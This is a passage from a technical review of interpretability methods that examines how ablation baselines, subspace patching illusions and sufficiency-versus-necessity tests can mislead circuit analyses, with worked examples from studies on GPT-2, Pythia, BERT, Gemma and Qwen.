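Grant and colleagues also compared natural and edited activations for three common methods of intervening on language models. With all three, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural samples differed from each other. This alone doesn't make the results wrong. Grant and colleagues call such a difference harmless if it has no effect on the later computation, and pernicious if it activates normally inactive pathways. The same edit can be harmless for one claim and not for another. For example, an unnatural value that cancels out two layers later affects a claim about the layer in between, even though it doesn't affect a claim about the final answer.

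### Baseline values in deletion tests

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two effects of replacing a component's output. The replacement removes information about the current input, the effect a deletion test should measure. It can also supply false information, which they call spoofing. Later layers may then treat the input as a different one, or they may receive contradictory information from the edited component and the intact ones. They never received such contradictions during training, so they can respond erratically.

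Two made-up components show how much the baseline value can matter. The first writes 9 or 11 equally often, and later layers subtract 10, so the output is −1 or 1. The second writes −1 or 1 equally often, and later layers use only its size, so the output is always 1. The table gives the average squared difference between the intact output and the output after deletion:

| Baseline value | Damage, first component | Damage, second component |
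|---|---|---|
| Zero | 101 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Value from a random input | 2 | 0 |
| Best constant | 1 | 0 |

For the first component, losing all information about the input raises the loss by 1, because the best remaining guess is 0. Setting the component to zero raises the loss by 101, because later layers turn that zero into an output of −10. Using its value from a random input raises the loss by 2 on average, because the output is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise. The second component carries no information that affects the output, so deleting it should not raise the loss. Replacing it with zero or its average does raise the loss, because both shrink the output to 0. So none of the three usual replacements is best for both components.

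The bottom row is optimal ablation, the method that Li and Janson propose. Let $M(x)$ be the network's normal output on input $x$, $M(x; a)$ its output when the component always writes $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss that measures the difference between them. The baseline value is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, E_x\bigl[\mathcal{L}(M(x; a),\, M(x))\bigr].$$

Any other method that ignores the current input replaces the activation with either a different constant or one chosen at random. Its expected loss is therefore an average of the losses from individual constants, which can't be lower than the smallest of those losses. Li and Janson conclude that any damage beyond what the optimal constant causes comes from spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do.

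"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measured the damage from ablating attention heads and MLP layers in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as replacing its output with zeros, 17.7% as much as using values from random inputs, and 33.0% as much as using its average. By the paper's argument, about two thirds of the component's apparent importance under average ablation was spoofing.

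Optimal ablation also ranked the components more like counterfactual ablation, which copies values from a prompt with different names, than mean or zero ablation did. The rank correlation was 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. This agreement is helpful, but counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard because it can't detect components that carry only what the two prompts share.

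A fitted constant can lie outside the component's natural range, and even the best one may slightly distort what later layers compute. It also depends on the prompts and the loss used to fit it. This dependence matters most in keep tests on circuits, which need many constants at once. Testing the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small would require fitting constants for the other 118 heads, or 7,552 numbers at 64 per head. These numbers can't carry information about a particular prompt, but they can push the network towards answers that are common in the fitting data.

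### Why circuit scores depend on the method

*Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit. They choose the baseline value, how finely to divide the network, whether to replace whole outputs or single connections, and which token positions to edit. They also choose whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to edit the circuit or everything outside it. The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same set of choices.

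Replacing activations with averages or values from other prompts usually keeps them closer to their natural range than replacing them with zeros or random noise. But it also makes the circuit's task easier, because these replacements supply whatever the prompts share. So if a circuit scores lower with zeros, the cause could be unnatural activations, a harder task, or both. Zeros and averages sometimes give similar results.

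Replacing whole outputs can also be a more lenient test than replacing connections. If a researcher replaces only the outputs of heads outside a circuit, the heads inside it can still exchange information through connections that the proposed circuit doesn't include. Replacing every connection outside the circuit prevents this. The circuit for indirect object identification specifies connections, but its original test replaced the outputs of whole heads.

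### Removing a shared path

A deletion can also give a false result by removing something that isn't specific to the component. *Beyond receptive fields* found such a case in convolutional networks that label each position in a long sequence, such as a genome. A convolution computes each output from nearby positions only, and stacking blocks of convolutions widens the span of positions that each output depends on. To measure the value of a wide span, researchers often take a trained network and remove the blocks that provide it.

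In these networks, the blocks also contained a normalisation step that used the whole sequence:

$$z_t = \gamma\,\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $x_t$ is the value at position $t$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over the sequence, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned constants. Every position therefore affects every other through $\mu$ and $\sigma$. Each group has 4,096 positions and 8 channels, so changing one other value affects $z_t$ only about 0.003% as much as changing $x_t$ does. But adding the same amount to all values leaves $z_t$ unchanged, so the small effects of the other values must together cancel the effect of $x_t$ exactly. An analysis that changes one position at a time could easily overlook this path.

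The path can provide most of the context a network uses. On an artificial task where labels seldom change along the sequence, a network whose convolutions reached only 9 positions was 96.7% accurate. The best possible accuracy was 97.6% using the whole sequence and at most 54.8% using only 9 positions.

Removing the blocks from a trained network also removes their normalisation, so the damage from both is counted as the effect of losing the wide span. On simulated genomes, the measured loss was 8.3 times as large as in networks trained from scratch without the blocks. On real genomes from the 1000 Genomes Project, it was 16.1 times as large. When normalisation was computed separately at each position, deletion and retraining gave nearly the same result, which is good evidence that normalisation shared across positions caused most of the discrepancy.

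Retraining shows what a new network can learn to do without the blocks, not what the original network used. The original network did depend on the blocks and their normalisation together, so the deletion result is correct for that combination. Transformers usually normalise each token separately, so they lack this path, but the same mistake is possible whenever a deletion removes a resource that several components use.

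### The subspace illusion

Patching can give false results even when the donor values come from real inputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that patching a direction in a component can change a network's answer even if that component plays no part in producing it.

Suppose a component writes two numbers, $(a, b)$, where $a$ is 1 if some feature is present and −1 if it is absent. Later layers read only $b$, which is always 0, so the component has no influence on the answer. Copying its entire output from an input with the feature to an input without it changes $(-1,\ 0)$ to $(1,\ 0)$, and later layers still receive 0.

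Now suppose the researcher copies only the part along $v = (1,\ 1)/\sqrt2$. The donor $(1,\ 0)$ has a projection of $1/\sqrt2$ on this direction, and the recipient $(-1,\ 0)$ has a projection of $-1/\sqrt2$. The patch adds the difference, $\sqrt2$, along $v$:

$$(-1,\ 0) + \sqrt2 \cdot \frac{(1,\ 1)}{\sqrt2} = (0,\ 1).$$

Later layers now receive 1, so the answer can change. Patching $a$ or $b$ alone would have had no effect, since nothing uses $a$, and $b$ is 0 on both inputs. Patching along the diagonal direction turns the difference in $a$ into a value of $b$ that never occurs naturally.

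PCA avoids this case because it looks only at how the outputs vary. All the natural outputs lie along $(1,\ 0)$, so this is the top principal direction. Patching it changes nothing that later layers read, and the keep test correctly finds no effect. A method that trains a direction for its effect does the opposite. If the direction makes an angle $\theta$ with $(1,\ 0)$, patching it changes $b$ by

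$$2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta = \sin 2\theta,$$

which is largest at 45°, the diagonal direction. Training would therefore select exactly the direction that gives the false result.

More generally, patching only the principal directions with non-zero variance can't change the activation along a direction in which the component never varies, because that direction is at right angles to all of them. PCA can still produce outputs the component never writes. For example, if a component writes (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) equally often, keeping only the top principal direction turns the last two outputs into (0, 0).

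Running both the keep and the deletion test doesn't solve the problem. In a small linear network from Makelov and colleagues, three neurons hold $(x,\ 0,\ x)$ for an input $x$. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so it equals $x$. A researcher could change the output from −1 to 1 by patching the third neuron, which gives $(-1,\ 0,\ 1)$. Patching along the direction $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(0,\ 1,\ -1)$, and the output is also $2 - 1 = 1$. Because the network is linear, each direction has a sufficiency score and a necessity score of 1. The scores are therefore the same for the neuron that normally carries the signal and for a direction that uses the second neuron, which is 0 on every input.

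### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in indirect object identification, where S-inhibition heads pass the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name comes first or second. To find a direction for this signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it changes the model's answers as intended. They applied DAS to the neurons of an MLP layer that lies between the two groups of heads but had shown no significant role in the circuit.

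The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A fall of 100% would make the two names equally likely.

| What the researchers patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of this direction that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
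| Whole residual stream after the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it removed nearly half of the logit difference. The layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its neuron space have no effect on its output. When the researchers removed the part of the trained direction that lay in those dimensions, most of the effect disappeared, as expected if the illusion had produced it.

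Alternatively, the layer may contain two real signals that normally cancel. If the effects roughly add up, the rest of the layer must have an effect of about −55%. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but find it unlikely. They expect similar directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and see no good reason why all these layers should contain signals that cancel. They consider the direction in the residual stream genuine, partly because further experiments supported its role in the circuit.

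### The reply by Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that Makelov et al.'s results are facts about distributed representations that good methods should be able to discover. Activity caused by real inputs will often have some component in directions that later layers don't read, so having such a component is no reason to dismiss a direction.

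Wu and colleagues support this argument with the third neuron in the small linear network, which both sides accept as genuine. The part of its direction $(0,\ 0,\ 1)$ that affects the output is $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$. They calculate that patching along this part gives only 20% of the original effect, so the test for illusions would reject the neuron.

The calculation uses the vector $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, which has length 0.45, but patching a subspace requires a direction of length 1. When rescaled to length 1, the vector produces the full effect. The readable part of the illusory direction rescales to the same vector, so it also produces the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the supposed loss in this example, although Wu and colleagues claim it would make their case stronger. The example shows that the test can't separate genuine from illusory directions in a network with only one output,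 not that the test rejects genuine directions.

Their more general point about the small network is sound, because rotating its three neurons would give the illusory direction the role of the genuine one without changing what the network computes. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge this. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream, which is a separate part of the model, so the distinction between used and unused routes is less arbitrary there.

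Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The trained direction flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by half with almost no change in behaviour, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. But the logit difference in this experiment started at about 3.5 on average, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6 logits, which is substantial but too small to change most answers.

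A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall, is more vulnerable to criticism because they trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction might only produce one particular answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, a trained direction flipped about 4% of answers when patched in the MLP layer and 70% in the residual stream, so neither group thinks the MLP layer carries much of the signal. They disagree about what a successful patch means. Finding a route the network doesn't normally use is a discovery if the goal is to learn whether some direction can control the network, but it is misleading if the goal is to explain how the network normally produces its answer.

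### How often trained directions use unused routes

How much this problem matters in practice depends on how often networks contain strong unused routes. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, first tested whether trained directions would use such routes if they existed. They added hidden units to GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B. Each unit became active only if the activity along some direction exceeded its highest value on any test prompt, so the models' answers to these prompts did not change. They switched the units off to see which successful patches depended on them.

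In one task, choosing between "he" and "she", researchers trained DAS directions on the altered models. For the three kinds of hidden unit that produced unusual values in single units, 81–100% of the successful patches got more than half of their effect from hidden units. This shows that training will find an effective unused route, but Liu and Chen had made these routes strong on purpose. It doesn't show how common such routes are in ordinary models.

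On the pronoun task, the distance from a patched activation to the nearest natural one identified false successes less well than chance in all four models. Patches that worked through hidden units were often closer to natural activations than patches that worked properly, so rejecting patches that move an activation too far from its natural values would not have been a reliable safeguard on this task.

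Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They restricted each neuron there to the range it normally has when the model gives the same answer, then measured how much of the patch's effect disappeared. This identified most false successes when hidden units pushed single neurons outside their normal ranges. It was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unusual.

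In the unaltered GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In unaltered Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a subject-verb agreement task, though this was a demanding setting where training could not use the directions that would normally carry the feature. The illusion therefore seems rare in the smaller models and plausible in at least one larger one, but the true rates may be higher because the method can miss unusual combinations of activations.

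### More than one sufficient subspace

A keep test can also succeed on several subspaces of the same component. In the linear network above, the third neuron and the direction $(1,\ 1,\ 0)/\sqrt2$ are at right angles, yet each has a sufficiency score of 1. The remaining direction, $(1,\ -1,\ 0)/\sqrt2$, has a score of −1, so the three scores add up to 1, as they must in an additive network.

*Discovering Functionally Sufficient Projections with Functional Component Analysis* (2025) reports a similar result for trained MLPs in an artificial setting. Its search found several mutually orthogonal subspaces that could each produce the same behaviour, and the paper warns against calling any one of them necessary. Redundant copies of a signal would give this result, but unused routes could too, so the number of sufficient subspaces doesn't show how many the network normally uses.

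In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) describe this as a problem of identifiability. An experiment can narrow the possible explanations to a group that all fit the evidence without showing which is correct. If two subspaces both restore a behaviour, more tests of the same kind on the same prompts won't distinguish them. The researcher needs an experiment in which the two subspaces should give different results.

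### Restoring a part is not the same as running it alone

When a researcher restores part of a component in an otherwise intact network, the result can depend on the rest of the network. Eight restored directions may be enough for the network to produce the right city's name only because other layers supply the rest of the sentence's meaning and turn the directions into an answer. The test shows that these directions are sufficient when those layers are intact.

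In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M long strings containing different numbers of two symbols and measured how the counts shifted its preference between two answer words. When one symbol came first in the string, ablating a single head removed 91% of the shift, and replacing that head's output with its average output for the opposite counts reproduced the shift almost exactly. The paper notes that the rest of the model remained active in both tests, so the results don't show that the head could produce the preference alone.

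If a researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores the clean outputs of a circuit's heads, those outputs can affect the answer through connections outside the circuit. Running the clean prompt and corrupting every connection outside the circuit prevents this, as *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* points out, so it is the better test of whether the circuit can work without the rest of the network.

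### Controls

To show that an effect is specific to a subspace, researchers compare it with the effect of matched random subspaces. Li and colleagues ablated eight heads chosen on symbol strings, which lowered accuracy on a separate language task by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of eight heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.8 points, so the number of heads removed does not by itself explain the larger loss.

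A control that deletes the same number of random dimensions may change the activations much less than the tested deletion. In the component where 100 neurons share a signal, the principal direction has a variance of 101, while a random direction has an average variance of 2. Deleting the principal direction typically changes the activations about seven times as much, which could do more damage even if its content didn't matter. A second control should therefore change the activations by the same amount as the tested deletion, but in a random direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a null edit, which goes through every step of the intervention but leaves the tested feature unchanged, so any effect comes from the procedure.

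Held-out inputs guard against directions, masks and baseline values that work only on the data used to choose them. How well they do this depends on how they differ from that data. For a direction that is supposed to represent where landmarks are, new wordings of the same two landmarks are a weak test, much weaker than landmarks that played no part in training. But held-out inputs don't rule out the subspace illusion, because a route the network doesn't normally use can work equally well on every prompt.

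Natural donor values reduce the risk of unusual activations, especially when researchers replace a whole component. When they replace only a subspace, the copied part may still conflict with the rest of the activation, so they should also check how later neurons respond. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers while training DAS directions, and the share of successes that relied mainly on hidden units fell from nearly all to under 5%. However, the penalty did not prevent false successes when training could not use the genuine directions.

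Finally, a researcher should test the complement and the whole component with the same inputs and baseline value. These tests can reveal a second sufficient subspace or, as in GPT-2's MLP layer, a complement that opposes the chosen direction. This control fails in the small linear network because the complements of the illusory direction and the genuine neuron both score 0. Comparing the neurons' activations with and without the patch exposes the false result, because the patch activates the second neuron, which is inactive on every natural input.

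## Language-model studies that ran both tests

When researchers test part of a language model for both sufficiency and necessity, the two scores sometimes agree almost exactly and sometimes differ more than a hundredfold. Redundancy is a common explanation for a large gap, but differences in the metric, baseline value or edit size can also cause it.

### Two scores on different scales

The sycophancy study by Jain and colleagues reports one of the largest differences. Gemma-2-9B-it responded to 948 situations in which someone feels pressure to agree, such as a manager asking an employee to approve a misleading report. It responded in a neutral role and in three sycophantic roles, each with a different motive.

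The sufficiency test used eight principal directions for each motive, but the necessity test used 32. The table gives the scores, with the standard deviation of the sufficiency scores in brackets:

| Motive | Sufficiency, layer 18 | Necessity, layer 18 | Necessity, layer 22 | Necessity, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 (2.30) | 0.0008 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Winning approval | 0.98 (0.34) | 0.0016 | 0.008 | 0.011 |
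| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 (2.32) | 0.0025 | 0.012 | 0.044 |

The paper compares sufficiency scores from layer 18 with necessity scores from layer 22. At layer 18, deleting the directions did only slightly more damage than deleting random ones. Of the three necessity scores, only the one for warmth peaked at layer 22, and the other two were higher at layer 26.

The sufficiency test adds the same vector to every neutral run and leaves the rest of the run in place, so it is not strictly a keep test. The results were fairly consistent for winning approval. The score for avoiding conflict was 0.57 with one direction, 1.53 with four, 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with sixteen. Jain and colleagues call this result unreliable, so the evidence for sufficiency is strong for only one of the three motives.

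The necessity scores are fractions of the damage from zeroing a whole layer, and other measurements in the paper suggest that this keeps them low. Near the end of the network, the predictions in the three sycophantic roles differed from the neutral predictions by a KL divergence of only 0.11, 0.10 and 0.05. A deletion that turned a sycophantic run into a neutral one would therefore produce a divergence of about that size. In a separate test, deleting ten attention heads gave divergences of 0.070, 0.052 and 0.061, which the paper reports as 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.7% of a full layer's effect, so zeroing a full layer must give divergences of about 1.6, 3.2 and 3.6.

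If the denominators were similar in the two tests, a perfect deletion of the role would have had necessity scores of only about 0.07, 0.03 and 0.01. The highest measured scores were 0.063, 0.011 and 0.044. This estimate is rough because the denominators may differ and because the deletion set the directions to zero instead of their neutral values. Still, a score of 0.06 could mean that the deletion removed most of the role's effect on the next token.

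The deletion also affected only the last token of the prompt, so the description of the role remained in earlier tokens, where attention heads in later layers could read it again. One head in layer 22 attends more strongly to that description in all three sycophantic roles than in the neutral one. This could explain why deletions at layer 18 had so little effect. If so, the backup information is in other tokens, not in other directions of the same activation.

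To check what the other directions contain, the researchers deleted the top ten directions at layer 18 and trained a new probe to identify the role. It recognised the neutral role every time but identified the three sycophantic roles correctly in only 41%, 29% and 31% of cases. The average, 33.5%, is about what guessing among three roles would give. The other directions therefore still contain information about whether Gemma is playing a sycophantic role, but little linear information about which one.

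In Jain and colleagues' study, attention heads 10 and 11 of layer 22 probably push the output in opposite directions, because deleting both did less damage (a KL divergence of 0.004) than deleting head 11 alone (0.011). The paper reports redundancy, concluding that the heads can substitute for each other. If they could, deleting both should do more damage than the two separate deletions combined, which totaled 0.019. As in the Geneformer study, the result was the opposite.

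The paper describes heads 3 and 9 of the same layer as cooperating because deleting both gave a KL divergence of 0.032, while the divergences from deleting each one alone sum to 0.018. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so two equal logit changes that add together would give about 0.036. Cooperation is therefore not needed to explain the result.

The sycophancy study doesn't establish that Gemma represents sycophancy redundantly. A fairer comparison would use the same layer and directions for both tests, replace the values along those directions with those from the neutral run, and divide both effects by the difference between the neutral and sycophantic runs.

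### An additive score with a threshold

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* comes closer to a fair comparison. The researchers ran BERT on texts written by people and by six language models, and recorded the activations of a special token at the start of each text. Across BERT's 12 layers, this token has 9,216 activation values, which the paper calls neurons. For each language model, they trained a linear probe on all 9,216 neurons to distinguish that model's texts from human ones. They used a second probe, trained with a penalty for using many neurons, to select the small sets of neurons to test.

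In the main sufficiency test, the researchers replaced the selected neurons' values in a human text with values from an AI text on the same kind of subject, then counted how often the first probe's classification changed from "human" to "AI". In the necessity test, they replaced the selected neurons' values with their averages and measured how much accuracy fell. As a control, they repeated both tests on random sets of the same number of neurons.

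An appendix describes what amounts to a true keep test. It replaces everything except the selected neurons with averages and uses the same probe as the deletion test. If every neuron had its average value, the probe would give the same answer for every text and be right half the time, because half of the texts are human. Measuring both tests from this 50% baseline gives these scores:

| Source of the AI texts | Intact accuracy | Accuracy with only the selected neurons | Sufficiency score | Necessity score | Answers flipped by donor values (random sets) |
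|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 96.8% | 0.96 | 0.001 | 1.23% (0.08%) |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 87.7% | 0.82 | 0.002 | 3.13% (0.32%) |
| MPT | 97.2% | 89.7% | 0.84 | 0.001 | 1.52% (0.14%) |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 92.5% | 0.90 | 0.002 | 1.73% (0.12%) |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 94.9% | 0.92 | 0.002 | 1.07% (0.11%) |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 82.1% | 0.79 | 0.026 | 8.15% (0.79%) |

The two tests used slightly different sets of neurons. The keep test used the 45 to 62 neurons that the selection found consistently, while the deletion test used all 53 to 92 found in each split of the data. This difference can't explain the result, because the larger sets should have made the deletions more damaging.

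The scores differ greatly even though a linear probe is additive. The probe outputs the log-odds that a text is AI-generated, which is the logarithm of the probability that it is divided by the probability that it isn't. If the metric were the log-odds instead of accuracy, the two scores would be equal for any set of neurons. Self-repair is also impossible here, because the researchers edited stored activations and only the probe ran afterwards.

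A small example shows the same pattern as the table. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are 0 when every neuron has its average value, the selected neurons add 2, and the others add 6, for a total of 8. Keeping only the selected neurons leaves 2, and deleting them leaves 6, so the answer is right both times. Measured on the log-odds, the selected neurons score 2/8 on both tests. If a donor text changes their contribution from 2 to −2, the total falls to 4 and the answer doesn't flip.

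The example also explains why so few donor values changed the answer, although keeping the same neurons preserved most of the accuracy. The other neurons are neutral in a keep test, but in a patching test they still support the original answer, so the selected neurons have to outweigh them. In one case the paper describes, where they did, the probe gave a human-written news article a 0.7% probability of being AI text, and replacing 62 neurons with values from an AI article raised it to 65.4%, a change in log-odds from about −5.0 to 0.6. The same set of donor texts flipped only 47 of 750 answers.

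*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* describes the signal as "easy to inject, hard to erase", but injecting it flipped at most 8% of answers, so it isn't easy to inject either. The selected neurons still had a far larger effect than random ones. Replacing activations with donor values is also a larger edit than replacing them with averages. If the average lies halfway between typical human and AI values, using a donor value changes the log-odds by twice as much.

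The probe was least accurate on the texts by Cohere's model, so more of them were probably close to the threshold, where a small change can flip the answer. This probably explains why they had the most flips and the only clear loss from deletion, 1.06 percentage points compared with 0.06 for random sets. The paper suggests that the signal is more localised for this model, but the keep test does not support this, because the selected neurons had their lowest sufficiency score on its texts.

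This study is therefore good evidence of redundancy in the answer, because the selected neurons and the remaining neurons are each usually enough to classify a text. It is not evidence that BERT has a mechanism for replacing lost neurons, or that any neuron's contribution to the log-odds has a duplicate.

### A direction that passes both tests

Some functions in language models are concentrated enough to pass both tests. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied how Pythia-1B makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The guard near the doctors", the model should prefer "is" to "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. The researchers paired each sentence with one that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, such as "The guards near the doctors".

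Their metric is the agreement gap, the log-probability of the right verb for the original sentence minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.48 on the original sentences and −3.48 on their partners. To test necessity, the researchers replaced a part's activation with its average. To test sufficiency, they replaced it with its value from the partner sentence. If $G$ is the agreement gap on the original sentence, $G'$ the gap on its partner, and $G_{\text{avg}}$ and $G_{\text{swap}}$ the gaps after the two edits, then

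$$\text{necessity} = \frac{G - G_{\text{avg}}}{G}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{G - G_{\text{swap}}}{G - G'}.$$

One attention head in layer 13 carries most of the information about the subject's number to the point where the model predicts the verb. Within this head's 256 dimensions, the researchers used DAS to train a single direction. The table shows the results on 192 pairs that had no part in the training:

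| Part replaced | Gap with averages | Necessity | Gap with swapped values | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole head | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| Trained direction | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The other 255 dimensions | 3.64 | −4.5% | 3.71 | −3.3% |

Both edits replace the same part, so neither is a keep test on its own. But replacing the other 255 dimensions with averages leaves only the trained direction, which makes it a keep test on that direction. Measured against the head's own effect, the scores are

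$$S = \frac{3.64 - 1.15}{3.48 - 1.15} \approx 1.07, \qquad N = \frac{3.48 - 1.01}{3.48 - 1.15} \approx 1.06.$$

The direction is therefore sufficient and necessary for what this head contributes. Both scores are slightly above 1 because the other dimensions push weakly towards the wrong verb.

The results also show that the later layers respond almost in proportion to the edit. Replacing the head's output with its average lowers the gap by 2.33, and swapping it lowers the gap by 4.73, almost exactly twice as much. An additive network would behave this way if the average lies halfway between the singular and plural values. A backup that could fully restore a missing signal would have kept the gap near 3.48 when the researchers replaced the output with its average. The later layers could still compensate for a fixed fraction of any loss, since that would preserve the proportion.

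DAS trains a direction for its effect, so the result could be a subspace illusion. However, patching the whole head has nearly the same effect as patching the direction, whereas in the GPT-2 case patching the whole MLP layer had no damaging effect. Replacing the value along the direction with its average also removes 71% of the agreement gap, even though DAS trained the direction only on swaps. A route that the model doesn't normally use probably wouldn't produce this result, because averaging removes only variation that is already present.

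Yao and colleagues then looked for the neurons that work with this head. They ranked MLP neurons with RelP, which multiplies each neuron's activation by an estimate of how strongly the agreement gap depends on it. They added a few neurons by hand and removed those that made little difference to either score. The final circuit consists of the head, ten neurons at the subject and eight at the position where the model predicts the verb. It scored 78% on necessity and 83% on sufficiency. The head together with all the MLP neurons in the layers and positions they considered scored 83% on necessity and 88% on sufficiency, but that set has about 6,000 times as many neurons.

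The circuit also worked on sentences that weren't used to find it. With relative clauses, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", the scores were 76–89%. On 80 Wikipedia sentences, necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%. The circuit failed when an adverb such as "often" came before the verb, so it doesn't cover everything the model does to make verbs agree. A head in layer 15 also carries some of the same information.

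### Concentration during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement long before its circuit took this form. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, it preferred the right verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end of training. At that point, two heads in layer 15 carried most of the information. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important. Many neurons that had sent information through a layer-15 head then began to send it through the layer-13 head.

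To measure concentration, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject and counted how many they needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach 50%. In Pythia-1B, they needed 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. The overall trend was towards fewer neurons, but the count did not fall steadily. They tested only powers of two and estimated the values in between, so small differences in these counts mean little.

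Mostly the same neurons remained important throughout. All 21 from step 18,000 were among the 42 from step 8,000, 20 were among the 41 from step 50,000, and 18 were in the final set. The count was therefore higher at step 50,000 because reaching half of the effect required additional neurons, not because the model had replaced the earlier ones.

Ten versions of the smaller Pythia-410M, trained from different random seeds, followed a similar course. The number of neurons usually fell until about halfway through training and then levelled off. In two versions it rose sharply again when their training loss jumped. None of the models in the study had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training.

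How well a component does on the two tests can therefore depend on when in training researchers run them, even if the model's behaviour hardly changes. Yao and colleagues don't explain why circuits become more concentrated, but they suggest that the model first uses whatever features are available and later develops a more specialised circuit from them.

### Copying values and setting them to zero

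Khemais's companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, compared patching and deletion in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on five pairs of indirect object identification prompts. The prompts in each pair reversed who gave an item to whom, so the right answer changed from one name to the other. The score was one name's logit minus the other's.

For each pair, an automatic search considered all 336 attention heads and 28 MLP layers. It copied outputs from the first prompt's run into the second and added whichever component brought the score closest to its value on the first prompt, up to six components. Khemais then set all six to zero in both runs and measured how much of the difference between the prompts remained. Subtracting the remaining share from 1 gives a necessity score on the same scale as the patching result:

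| Names | Share restored by patching | Share removed by zeroing | Difference between patching and deletion reported in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.678 |
| Alice and Bob | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.489 |
| Sarah and Tom | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.546 |
| Anna and Mike | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.852 |
| Lucy and Sam | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.224 |

The differences in the last column are larger because they compare patching with the effect of zeroing on only the first prompt. For Mary and John, the score was 8.20 on the first prompt and −6.37 on the second, a difference of 14.57. Patching has to cover that whole difference to score 1, but removing the preference completely on the first prompt covers only 8.20, or 56% of it. If the paper divides both effects by 14.57, the two effects would differ by 0.44 even if the six components carried the entire preference.

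The paper attributes the mismatch to patching and deletion being different operations, as in Khemais's theorem, so redundancy isn't needed to explain it. On the common scale, patching exceeds deletion by only 0.07 to 0.24 for four of the five pairs. For these pairs, most of the information that distinguishes the prompts passes through the six components.

The Anna and Mike case is much more likely to involve redundancy. Copying six components restored the whole difference, but setting the same six to zero left 76% of it in place. The rest of the network must therefore be able to carry most of the distinction without them. Other heads could already carry the same information, or later heads could start to do so after the deletion, as GPT-2's backup name movers do. Freezing the later components would help distinguish the two explanations.

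The evidence comes from only one pair of prompts. Zeros may also be unnatural values for these components, and the paper does not compare deleting them with deleting six random components. The search favours sufficiency because it selects components by how well they restore the answer, without testing whether the model can do without them. The finding that none of the six was superfluous therefore means only that each one improved the patch.

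For three of the five pairs, Khemais also zeroed one head and one MLP layer, separately and together. The joint effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7%, 12% and 33% of their combined size. Parts of the circuit therefore don't always act additively, but the departures from additivity were moderate in these three cases.

The components varied between pairs too. One head in layer 25 appeared in all five sets and one in layer 19 appeared in four, while most of the other 16 components appeared in only one. Some of this variation may mean the model uses different routes for different names. But if several components can restore the answer equally well, small differences between prompts could also determine which one the search picks.

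### The search method and the baseline value

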